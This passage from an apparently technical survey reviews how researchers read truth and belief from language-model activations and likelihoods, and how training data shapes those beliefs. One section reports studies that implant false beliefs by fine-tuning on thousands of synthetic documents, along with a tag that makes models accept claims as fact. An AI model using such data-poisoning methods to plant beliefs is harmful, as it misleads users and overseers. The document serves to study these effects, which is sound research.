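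A probe's accuracy also needs to be compared with that of simple guesses. Suppose seven boxes hold three objects each, and a probe must decide which of the 21 objects are in a particular box. Always answering "not in this box" is right for 18 of them, or 86 percent. Comparisons with untrained networks and static embeddings show how much of the result depends on training and on processing the words in context.

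Information that the network has clearly learned may still not affect its output. Researchers can test whether it does by editing the activations, as they did for release dates, beakers and Othello-GPT's board. A successful edit shows that the information can affect the output in the cases tested, but not that the model uses it for every relevant question.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* by showing that a linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. They fed points from a square through a network with random weights. Once the network had about a hundred outputs, a linear probe could recover both coordinates of each point almost perfectly. The probe succeeds because each output is a random function of the point's position, and with enough such functions, some weighted sum of them comes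 close to the position itself.

They propose three further tests. The first runs the probe backwards and measures how much of the variation in the activations the coordinates explain:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = \frac{\text{variance explained by the coordinates}}{\text{total variance of the activations}}.$$

At a width of 1,024, this was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for one trained, with a penalty on large weights, to report the coordinates. The second test checks whether the coordinates account for the directions in which the activations vary most, and the third checks whether a probe trained under one condition works under another. Kutluozen and colleagues applied all three tests to DINOv3, an image model, using cartoon scenes in two visual styles. The reverse score was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the same network before training. When the style changed, the correlation between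 predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. The trained model had learned something about position, but its activations mainly represented other things.

They tested only image models and left language models to future work. Their random-network argument probably applies less to place names, because a picture contains the position of every object in it, whereas the words "Caspian Sea" do not contain a latitude. The argument is a greater concern for probes of situations, where the passage supplies the facts. A low reverse score would also be unsurprising in a language model, because the model has to represent far more than geography. Even with a low score, a probe could still read out the geography.

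For extracting beliefs, transfer to new conditions matters more. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, relate it to the angle between a concept's directions in two contexts. Suppose researchers train a probe to distinguish squares from circles using only red shapes, then apply it to blue ones. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between the red and blue directions, the error rate on blue shapes is approximately

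$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\|u_{\text{blue}}\|}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\|u_{\text{blue}}\|$ is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the blue shapes along the probe's direction. If the fraction equals 2, the error is about 2 percent when the directions coincide, 16 percent when $\alpha = 0.5$, and 50 percent when they are at right angles. A probe can therefore be nearly perfect on the subject that supplied its labels and useless on another, even if the network represents the concept clearly in both.

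## Reading truth and belief from activations and likelihoods

Truth is harder to probe for than latitude, because a probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting popular opinion or how natural a sentence sounds. Researchers need to test the probe on cases where truth differs from these, such as negated sentences, claims by unreliable characters and common misconceptions.

### A search without labels

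Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth in a model's activations without giving the probe any right answers. They reasoned that truth obeys logic and that few other features of a text do. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, $x^+$, which ends in "Yes", and $x^-$, which ends in "No". A linear probe gives each text a probability $p$ of being true. Training minimises the average, over all the questions, of

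$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" for the question "Are cats mammals?", the loss is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$. The loss would be 0.25 if the probe gave 0.5 to both answers, and 1.45 if it gave 0.9 to both. In the first case, CCS averages 0.9 and $1 - 0.2$, which gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85.

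A probe could reach zero loss just by detecting whether the last word is "Yes". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and did the same for "No". A probe that gave 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" would also have a loss of 0.05. CCS therefore sorts answers into two groups without showing which group is true, much as truth discovery can swap true and false. For scoring, they used whichever labelling was more accurate. They also noted that conjunctions could in principle show which group is true, since joining a true statement to a false one with "and" makes a false one.

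On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across five models of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2 percent of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82 percent. The misleading examples had little effect on the other models, so only one model showed a probe staying accurate while the answers got worse. Most of the datasets also tested judgments about a supplied text, such as whether a film review was positive, rather than knowledge of the world.

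### Consistent features that are not knowledge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd, both terms of the loss are zero for every question. This proves that such a probe exists, but not that training a linear probe on real activations would find it, so the researchers also ran experiments.

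In one experiment, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews, and ran CCS on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance, 50 percent, and many runs of CCS identified the added word perfectly. In another, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

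Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes may have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end, rather than tracking her beliefs. That explanation doesn't apply to a further experiment, because its prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text in question. In this experiment, Alice classified texts by topic but always answered wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs gave her wrong answer when the text was about a company but did well on other topics. Simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

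CCS also agreed closely with a method that ignores consistency and just finds the direction in which the activations vary most, so the consistency condition apparently had little effect on the result. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the underlying assumption is that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining feature will be knowledge.

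Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because the beliefs of political groups, cultures and superstitious people all help to predict text on the internet. Adding more laws of logic to the loss wouldn't remove these features, since a flat-earther's beliefs can be coherent too. Choosing among the features requires outside information, as in truth discovery.

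### Truth directions and the word "not"

Labelled statements are one source of such information. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, collected simple statements that nobody disputes, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". The direction from the average activation of false statements, $\mu^-$, to that of true ones, $\mu^+$, is

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

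They call a probe that uses this direction a mass-mean probe. To find which activations to probe, they gave Llama-2-13B a prompt ending with the claim that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced some of its activations with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacing the activations at the end of the statement, including its full stop, moved the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", so those activations carry information that affects the output.

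Probable text can be false, as negated statements show. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. In Llama-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. A probe that detects probable text would therefore appear to detect truth on plain statements but fail on negated ones.

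Many probes do fail on them. Marks and Tegmark suggest that activations contain both truth and a feature such as "close association", which links Paris with France whether or not the sentence contains "not". Suppose these features lie at right angles and have strengths $T$ and $A$. Plain statements then give a truth direction proportional to $(A, T)$, and negated ones give $(-A, T)$. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is

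$$\frac{T^2 - A^2}{T^2 + A^2}.$$

When association dominates, the directions are nearly opposite and the probe gets negated statements backwards. When association and truth are equally strong, the directions are at right angles, and when truth dominates, they coincide. Marks and Tegmark saw this progression from early to late layers of Llama-2-13B.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how well truth probes work at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They used AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained on plain statements about cities scored almost 1 on such statements from layer 4, but close to 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, before recovering in the middle layers. Earlier researchers had proposed a two-dimensional representation of truth after studying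 a single layer. Poulis and colleagues found that the two features happened to be equally strong at that layer.

Model size also helps. In Llama-2-13B, the direction for "x is larger than y" was opposite to that for "x is smaller than y", whereas in the 70B model the two roughly agreed. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the published probes with a classifier that sees only the wording. When trained on "larger than" statements, that classifier gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because it has learned that a big first number means "true". On the same test, the mass-mean probe was right 7 percent of the time on the 13B model and 55 percent on the 70B model. The larger model's probe therefore no longer followed the misleading cue, but it was barely better than guessing.

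### New subjects and added context

Truth directions that work on statements containing "not" can still fail on other kinds of statement. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions worked well for recalled facts but broke down when a model had to keep intermediate results, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. Telling the model to assess correctness changed the directions and sometimes improved transfer.

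*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and applied them to three other question sets, where they scored from 0.39 to 0.66 (0.5 is chance). On a fourth set they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, but a probe trained on that set reached 0.99, and its direction was almost at right angles to the one from TruthfulQA. The feature that marked correct answers evidently differed from set to set. Training on several sets together helped, adding 31 and 28 percentage points on two of them for the model Qwen2-7B.

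*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports more favourable results for Llama-3.3-70B, in which probes for any of five types of truth also worked on the other four. They missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Probes transferred better between truth and sycophancy in base models than in chat models, so later training seems to have made the representations of the two less alike. A probe trained on all the domains at once did well on each, which shows that those domains share a direction, but not that it would work on a new domain. The most recent survey of the evidence, in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), also lists weak transfer to new data as a limitation of probes, along with sensitivity to paraphrases and typing errors.

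Statements in real documents come with context, which also affects how a model represents truth. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) prompted four models to support a statement and then to refute it, and subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true one. They did this with and without a relevant passage in the prompt and measured the angle between the two vectors. The angle was close to 90 degrees in the early layers and smallest in the middle ones, but never zero. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did. Passages that agreed with what it had learned turned the vector at most 2.5 degrees further than random text, and sometimes less.

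These angles may have little to do with truth. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for any one statement reverses both vectors and leaves the angle between them unchanged. The experiment could therefore be measuring how context affects the difference between agreeing and disagreeing.

### Why imitation might produce a truth direction

Sentences in pre-training text are not labelled true or false, so any truth direction in a network needs explaining. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A network that detects one false statement can then predict the next one more accurately.

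They tested this on sequences that contain two facts, each made of a subject, such as the capital of France, and an attribute, such as Paris. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Suppose $\rho = 0.99$ and there are 512 possible attributes. After a false first fact, a network that ignores it gives each wrong second attribute a probability of $0.01/512$. A network that has registered the falsehood gives it $1/512$, a hundred times as much. When there are many attributes, the average saving in loss is close to

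$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho),$$

which is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits when 99 percent are.

A one-layer transformer learned the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches. A linear probe began to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, and around the same time the network became less confident after a falsehood. In the simplified version that the researchers analysed mathematically, the network compares the attribute it has memorised with the one in the text. If they match, they partly cancel and leave a shorter vector. The next step rescales all vectors to the same length, which amplifies what remains of the short ones and makes the next prediction more confident.

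Larger models behave as the theory predicts. Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer in a test sentence about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction to its activations tended to raise that probability again.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that pairs of events labelled "certainly false" appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reports that a bridge did not collapse, the collapse would be labelled "certainly false", so the figure may reflect clusters of denials rather than errors.

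A more serious limit is that "true" in this experiment means the attribute that usually goes with the subject in the training data, and falsehoods are random. If 80 percent of documents said that people use ten percent of their brains, the network would put that myth on the true side and a neurologist's correction on the false side. By itself, this mechanism produces a direction that represents agreement with what the text usually says.

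### Kinds of author

A true minority view could still be classed with true statements if the people who hold it are usually right about other things. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models group authors into "personas", one of which consists of sources that tend to be truthful and write alike.

To test this, they built an artificial world of arithmetic in which each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, $\mathrm{op}(3, 2)$ might truly be 5, by addition, while some authors give 1, by subtraction. In one version, two authors used the true meaning of every operator at least 80 percent of the time, and two others used it at most 20 percent of the time. In the other version, each author was reliable about different operators, so no group was truthful in general. Probes trained on half the operators predicted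 whether the network would answer truthfully on the other half, and they did better when there was a truthful group.

In a related experiment, the training data omitted one operator for some of the authors. When the data included a truthful group, the network predicted that an author who had been right about three operators would be right about the fourth. Without that group, it predicted that the same author would be wrong, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about that operator. The network's activations encoded both the true and the false answer for every author, which suggests that it computes both and then selects one based on the author.

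In Alpaca, a real language model, a probe on the question alone could partly predict whether the answer would be truthful, scoring about 65 percent. Training Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised its truthfulness on unrelated ones from 39 to 74 percent, while training on ordinary trivia did not help. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error. Some of the larger gain may come from habits that suit TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the right answer.

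On this account, a model trained to imitate text can favour true claims over popular ones, much as truth discovery gives more weight to reliable sources. The account also limits what the resulting direction can mean, because a direction that marks reliable authors would also mark their shared mistakes as true. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most experts in a field accept, and they don't expect models to generalise to subjects where the training data contains no truthful statements.

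### What is true and what sounds true

Wen and colleagues (September 2026) found that OLMo3 alternated during pre-training between tracking what is true and tracking what sounds true. Their labelled examples, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, fit both rules. The two rules give different answers on the test claims, which were 287 surprising truths, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper, and 277 misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

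Apertus, another family of open models, switched in the same way. The switches also appeared when the researchers measured probabilities instead of counting right answers. The same study found similar, abrupt switches on an arithmetic test. The larger OLMo3 model's score fell from 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens to 0 percent after 2.19 trillion, then rose to 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. A single further training step barely changed the models' behaviour, so the switches were not just noise from the latest batch of text.

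The study measured only answers, and a model that answers by plausibility may still represent truth in its activations. But a probe trained on obvious claims would have the same ambiguous labels, which fit both truth and plausibility, so it could learn to detect either. A high score on other obvious claims would not show which it had learned.

### Comparing likelihoods under two labels

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, need neither a probe nor labelled examples. Their October study measures how probable a model finds a claim $y$ after the words "The following statement is factually true:", and again with "false" in place of "true". If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the two likelihoods and true and false claims are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

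$$P(\text{true} \mid y) = \frac{q_1(y)}{q_1(y) + q_0(y)}.$$

The comparison can cancel out a claim's popularity. Suppose, for example, that the brain myth has a likelihood of 0.02 after "true" and 0.08 after "false", because people often quote it to debunk it, and that its negation has likelihoods of 0.004 and 0.002. The myth is more common than its negation under either label, but it gets a probability of 0.2 and its negation gets 0.67. The two probabilities don't sum to one because the method treats each claim separately. The result also depends on writers attaching the right labels. If most people who write "factually true" believe the myth, it will get a high probability.

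Srey and colleagues tested the method on 48,680 short statements in eight languages, using 12 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters. In English, its AUROC was 0.778, compared with 0.744 for asking the model whether the statement was true and 0.725 for the statement's plain likelihood. The contrast therefore adds a little information beyond the statement's likelihood. Averaged over the eight languages, asking directly did about as well (0.694 against 0.689). In Hindi and Thai, the method scored only about 0.6.

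The researchers emphasise calibration, on which the method had the lowest average error, 0.115. Much of this comes from dividing the logarithm of $q_1/q_0$ by the number of tokens, which pulls every probability towards 0.5. If the brain myth were ten tokens long, its probability would move from 0.2 to 0.47. The method's average squared error was 0.241, while a system that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. When the researchers made nine claims in ten true or nine in ten false without supplying that proportion to the method, the calibration error rose to as much as 0.4, the same as for a constant answer of 0.5. Supplying the correct proportion reduced it to as little as 0.04.

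Later training weakened the signal. The AUROC averaged 0.736 for base models and 0.652 for instruction-tuned models prompted in their chat format. A base model may therefore be better for finding what the training text implies about a claim, even though a chat model usually gives better answers.

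## Training experiments on what models come to believe

Probes and likelihoods can show what a trained model has learned, but not from which documents. To find out, researchers choose the training text themselves and measure how the model's answers change. Most use fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on new examples. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether marking who said what in the training text would change what a model believes.

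### Joining evidence from separate documents

A model that learns about the world from text has to combine facts spread across different documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between well-known cities and Paris, which the examples called "City 50337". One distance places the unknown city on a circle, and three such circles usually share only one point, so the examples together identify the city even though none contains its name. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from Paris. They also added noise so the model could not recognise a distance it had memorised.

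The researchers hid five cities in this way, with about 5,000 training examples for each. The fine-tuned models then named the right city 56 percent of the time. When asked to choose a typical local food, with wrong options from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57 percent. The training examples included no such questions, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. Training must therefore have linked the labels to information the models already had about the cities.

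The link did not hold for every answer. The models were off by an average of 283 kilometres on distances to faraway cities but did worse on cities within 2,000 kilometres, probably because their training had included no such short distances. If they had one coherent map, models that could name Paris could also give its distance from London.

The other four tasks hid facts of different kinds:

| Task | Training examples | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
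|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single tosses | Each coin's bias | Low accuracy, but some sensitivity to the bias |
| Functions | One input and output at a time | The formula | Most simple formulas right, more complex ones often wrong |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden bits are odd or even | The value of each bit | Average probability of 80% for the right value |

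The coin task is the closest to weighing testimony, because each toss is weak evidence. Telling a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 tosses. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell from a model's probabilities which of these biases it had trained on, so the models had accumulated evidence over many separate examples. The models were much worse at combining two things they had inferred, and beat the baseline by only 6 percent when they had to apply one learned function to the output of another.

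GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, and Llama 3 gave similar results on the parity task. All of these models are far behind current ones, so newer models may not have the same failures. The experiments also did not include sources that lie, for instance about where Paris is, because every training example was accurate apart from random noise. Using better models would not remove this limitation.

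### Learning which sources to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can learn that one source deserves more belief than another. They gave famous people random strings of letters as aliases. They then fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions, which link an alias to a person, and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a reliable definition linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, xyz was a queen in the answers.

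In a second stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, each marked with one of the tags. These definitions were all correct, and nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Yet it later answered questions about a new alias better when its definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but held across 20 runs with different tags and aliases. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was larger in bigger ones.

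A possible mechanism is that a training step on one text also changes the loss on others. Let $g_d$ be the gradient of the loss on a definition, which is the direction in the space of the model's weights that raises this loss fastest. Let $g_q$ be the gradient for a question about the same alias. A step of size $\eta$ on the definition changes the loss on the question by

$$\mathcal{L}_q(\theta - \eta\, g_d) - \mathcal{L}_q(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_d \cdot g_q.$$

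A definition helps more with a question when their gradients align more closely. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found closer alignment for new definitions with the reliable tag, but could not establish why. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes this behaviour as inference to an explanation, in which a source's reliability is a hypothesis that explains the data.

When the reliable tag was right only 95 percent of the time and the unreliable one 5 percent, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than right definitions with the unreliable tag, even though questions in the training data showed which definitions were wrong. The model may also have learned to distrust one source rather than to trust the other. On direct questions about whom an alias stood for, it did better when the definition had a tag it had never seen before than when it had the reliable tag. The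 researchers could not explain this result.

The model does not seem to have stored which source each definition came from. Linear probes could not tell from its activations which tag an alias's definition had carried, though they succeeded when the alias came before the tag in the definition. If a source's reliability only affects how much a model absorbs during training, telling the model later that the source was a fraud cannot correct it, because the model has no record of which claims to discount. The result suggests that ordinary training may not keep such a record, though a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing.

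Models can use a source's record of accuracy when it is in the prompt. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a prompt about two villagers who forecast the level of a river, with a log in which one had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. For new forecasts, the models gave the better forecaster's claims between 15.5 and 41.1 points more credence on a 100-point scale. Taking the records at face value would produce a gap of 40 points, with credences of 90 and 50.

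Five of the six models also gave the better forecaster more credence about other natural causes, such as whether goat pens caused a summer fever. These five gave almost no extra credence to the same person's claims about spirits, and in four of them this difference remained when the prompt described a world in which people believe spirits exist. Some limit like this is reasonable, because skill with rivers is poor evidence of knowledge about spirits. The task was also much easier than learning from a corpus, because the whole record fitted in one prompt, whereas in training data a source's successes and failures may be thousands of documents apart.

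### Web addresses as source labels

Many real documents come with a web address that identifies their source. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90 percent of pre-training and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 percent without the labels. Ordinary training took 240 billion tokens to reach the same average. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, rose from 35.2 to 38.5 percent with the labels. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the TruthfulQA gain is only suggestive.

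The labels also worked when the researchers scrambled the addresses into meaningless codes, so they concluded that the main benefit comes from grouping documents by source. Truth discovery needs this grouping to estimate each source's reliability. But topic labels written by a language model also worked, even though a topic doesn't indicate reliability, so the gain may come from learning how different kinds of text are written.

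On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7 percent with no web address added to the question, 60.9 percent with a trivia site's address and 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board. Addresses that the researchers chose to suit each benchmark, such as the invented www.factquizmaster.com, also helped slightly. An invented site has no record of accuracy, so the model must have been responding to what the name suggests.

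A model trained only on documents labelled with their addresses did much worse on questions without an address, scoring 28.8 percent instead of 42.7 on a set of hard science questions. Scientist AI's Predictor could face a similar mismatch, because most of its records would be labelled as communication acts while its users would ask about plain claims. Gao and colleagues solved the problem by ending training with unlabelled documents. Contextualized training can't do this, because everything in an unlabelled document would count as fact. The model would have to learn how to handle plain claims from the verified facts, which may be few in some subjects.

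### How deeply models believe false documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested what happens when the training text is consistently wrong. They used 24 false claims, one of which was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

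The models applied such claims as well as repeating them. They used the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and other implanted claims affected estimates several steps removed from them. Most of the beliefs persisted when the models were told that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In a separate test on a reasoning model, thinking for longer made almost no difference. Ordinary truth probes also classified most of the implanted claims as true, so a probe meant to detect truth from activations can instead detect what the training documents said.

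Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, including some true statements implanted in the same way. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its original training data ends) and three of the five about earlier events. For these plausible claims, the probes found no linear sign of falsehood in the model's activations.

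Trained beliefs were more fragile when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. The new documents had evidently not replaced the old belief in every context.

The same study tested whether models give less weight to copies, as a careful reader would. Replacing the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of one text made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions. The model did worse on tests of indirect consequences when trained on the paraphrases, so variety helped connect the claim to other knowledge. For the more plausible claims, training repeatedly on 2,000 documents worked about as well as training once on 40,000.

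The documents' apparent credibility also mattered little. The researchers rewrote them to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and found no difference in belief. The tag experiment, which seems to conflict with this result, differed in two ways. Its tags had a record of being right or wrong in the training data, and each alias had a single definition rather than thousands of documents repeating it. Many independent sources can rightly outweigh credibility, but these documents were not independent, because they were all written to support the same story.

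Credibility may still have had some effect, since replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some of the tests. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) found a similar insensitivity to credibility in prompts. Adding a citation to a claim raised the average error rate of all seven models tested, whether the citation was real or invented, and the prestige of the journal or other venue made little difference.

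### Denials and other people's words

Contextualization would be of little use if a model absorbed a claim regardless of the words around it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a small test of this by replacing their random tags with "is" and "is not". When they asked whom an alias stood for, the model had learned more from the "is" definitions. When they asked about the person's attributes, such as country of residence, "is" had no advantage. The model may have absorbed the association between alias and person from both kinds of definition, or it may have learned too little from either to answer questions about attributes.

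*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence about attribution. The researchers fine-tuned ten models on brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each set of reactions came from one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or being lovable, but rarely named the belief. The researchers then described new situations and had the models choose among six replies, one for each belief. The questions covered topics absent from the training, such as how to explain a setback or cope with it. Before training, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief 16.7 percent of the time, and training raised this by 14 to 24 percentage points.

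As with the hidden city, the models had learned something that the examples implied but seldom stated. Training on the sentences from which the belief was hardest to infer produced a smaller effect, but the effect carried over to other kinds of question in about the same proportion. The training also affected unrelated tasks. Models trained on reactions from the belief of being incapable replied "I don't know" three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief when asked questions they had previously answered correctly.

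Wu and colleagues then presented the same sentences as another person's thoughts, introduced by "Sam thought", which is close to the form of a communication act. In the three models they tested, the effect on untrained questions fell from 22.0 to 16.5 points, from 19.2 to 15.6 and from 18.9 to 15.4, so about three quarters to four fifths of it remained.

The attribution had some effect on whom the belief was about. Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgements of Sam slightly more than their judgements of themselves, while models trained on first-person replies did the reverse. But judgements about Jordan, who never appeared in the training data, changed almost as much, within 2.4 points of the others. A human reader would not infer anything about Jordan from learning that Sam feels incapable.

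These are attitudes rather than factual claims, and a model might separate speakers better when they disagree about facts, such as those of chemistry. The fine-tuning data also contained only one outlook at a time. Mixing in replies expressing a second belief weakened the effect, so ordinary text with many conflicting speakers should produce less of it. Still, the result shows that putting a speaker's name at the start of a sentence does not keep a model from adopting what follows.

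### A tag that means "this is true"

Contextualization also needs the opposite label, one that marks a statement as fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, show that a model can learn such a label. They began each training example with a claim inside a special tag and followed it with a document that treated the claim as true. Most of the claims were false, but some were true so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They then put new claims in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from.

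Before training, an eight-billion-parameter model did this in 9 percent of its answers to simple questions. The figure rose to 65 percent after training with 100 different claims and to 86 percent with 10,000. The model's activations also showed little sign that it treated the tagged claims as false. Its belief was weaker than that of models trained on one claim each, especially when a user challenged the answer.

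The experiment is encouraging for contextualization because the model learned what the tag meant from examples and applied it to new content. But the model also accepted false statements because they appeared in the place reserved for facts. If a sorting error in a contextualized dataset put a myth there, a model could accept the myth as true.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning models on model-written text that the same models rated as true improved the accuracy of their writing more than fine-tuning on verified facts. One concern is that training a model on correct facts it hasn't already learned teaches it to assert other things it hasn't learned. This is a problem for systems that write answers, but it may not affect one that only assigns probabilities.

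### Predicting a claim's words and judging the claim

All of these models predict text, and none was trained to give the probability that a claim is true. Training a model on a sentence that begins "Sam thought" makes Sam's words more probable after that phrase. The same weight changes can also make those words more probable elsewhere, and the loss on that sentence does not penalise this. Scientist AI's Predictor is meant to give "Sam said $x$" and "$x$" separate but consistent probabilities, so its training could in principle correct this side effect.

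Some spillover is correct because testimony is evidence, but the amount should depend on the source's reliability. The experiments with synthetic documents suggest that ordinary training gives little weight to how credible a source appears. The experiment with reliable and unreliable tags shows that a model can learn to tell sources apart, though only weakly, when the data show which one is right.

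Labels alone are therefore unlikely to be enough, and contextualization depends on a training objective that nobody has fully specified. A fair test would train two copies of a model on the same contextualized records, one to predict their words and the other to assign probabilities to whole statements. Researchers could include sources with known error rates, and denials as well as assertions, then ask both copies about the claims without their context. If only the second copy adjusted its probabilities in the right direction and by roughly the right amount for each source, the improvement would be due to the objective. If both copies favored whichever claims the records repeated most often, changing the format of the data would have achieved little.

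## Writing out a model's beliefs and testing whether they agree

Researchers can also ask a trained model what is true, write down its answers and check whether they agree. This requires no access to activations or training data, so it works on commercial models too. The beliefs a model states may differ from those a probe would find inside it, but the stated beliefs are the ones users see.

### From quiz questions to a knowledge base

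In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Fabio Petroni and colleagues asked whether a language model could serve as a database of facts. Their benchmark, LAMA, turned facts into sentences with a blank for the model to fill. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025), Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues object that such tests measure only the knowledge the benchmark covers. LAMA has about 50,000 items, a small fraction of what a model might assert.

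GPTKB takes its subjects from the model's own output. It starts with one entity, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and prompts the model for facts about him as triples, such as (Vannevar Bush, bornIn, Everett). The model then identifies which objects are named entities. Each new one, here Everett, becomes the subject of another prompt, and the process repeats.

There have been three large runs. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) gives the figures for the first, *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes the latest.

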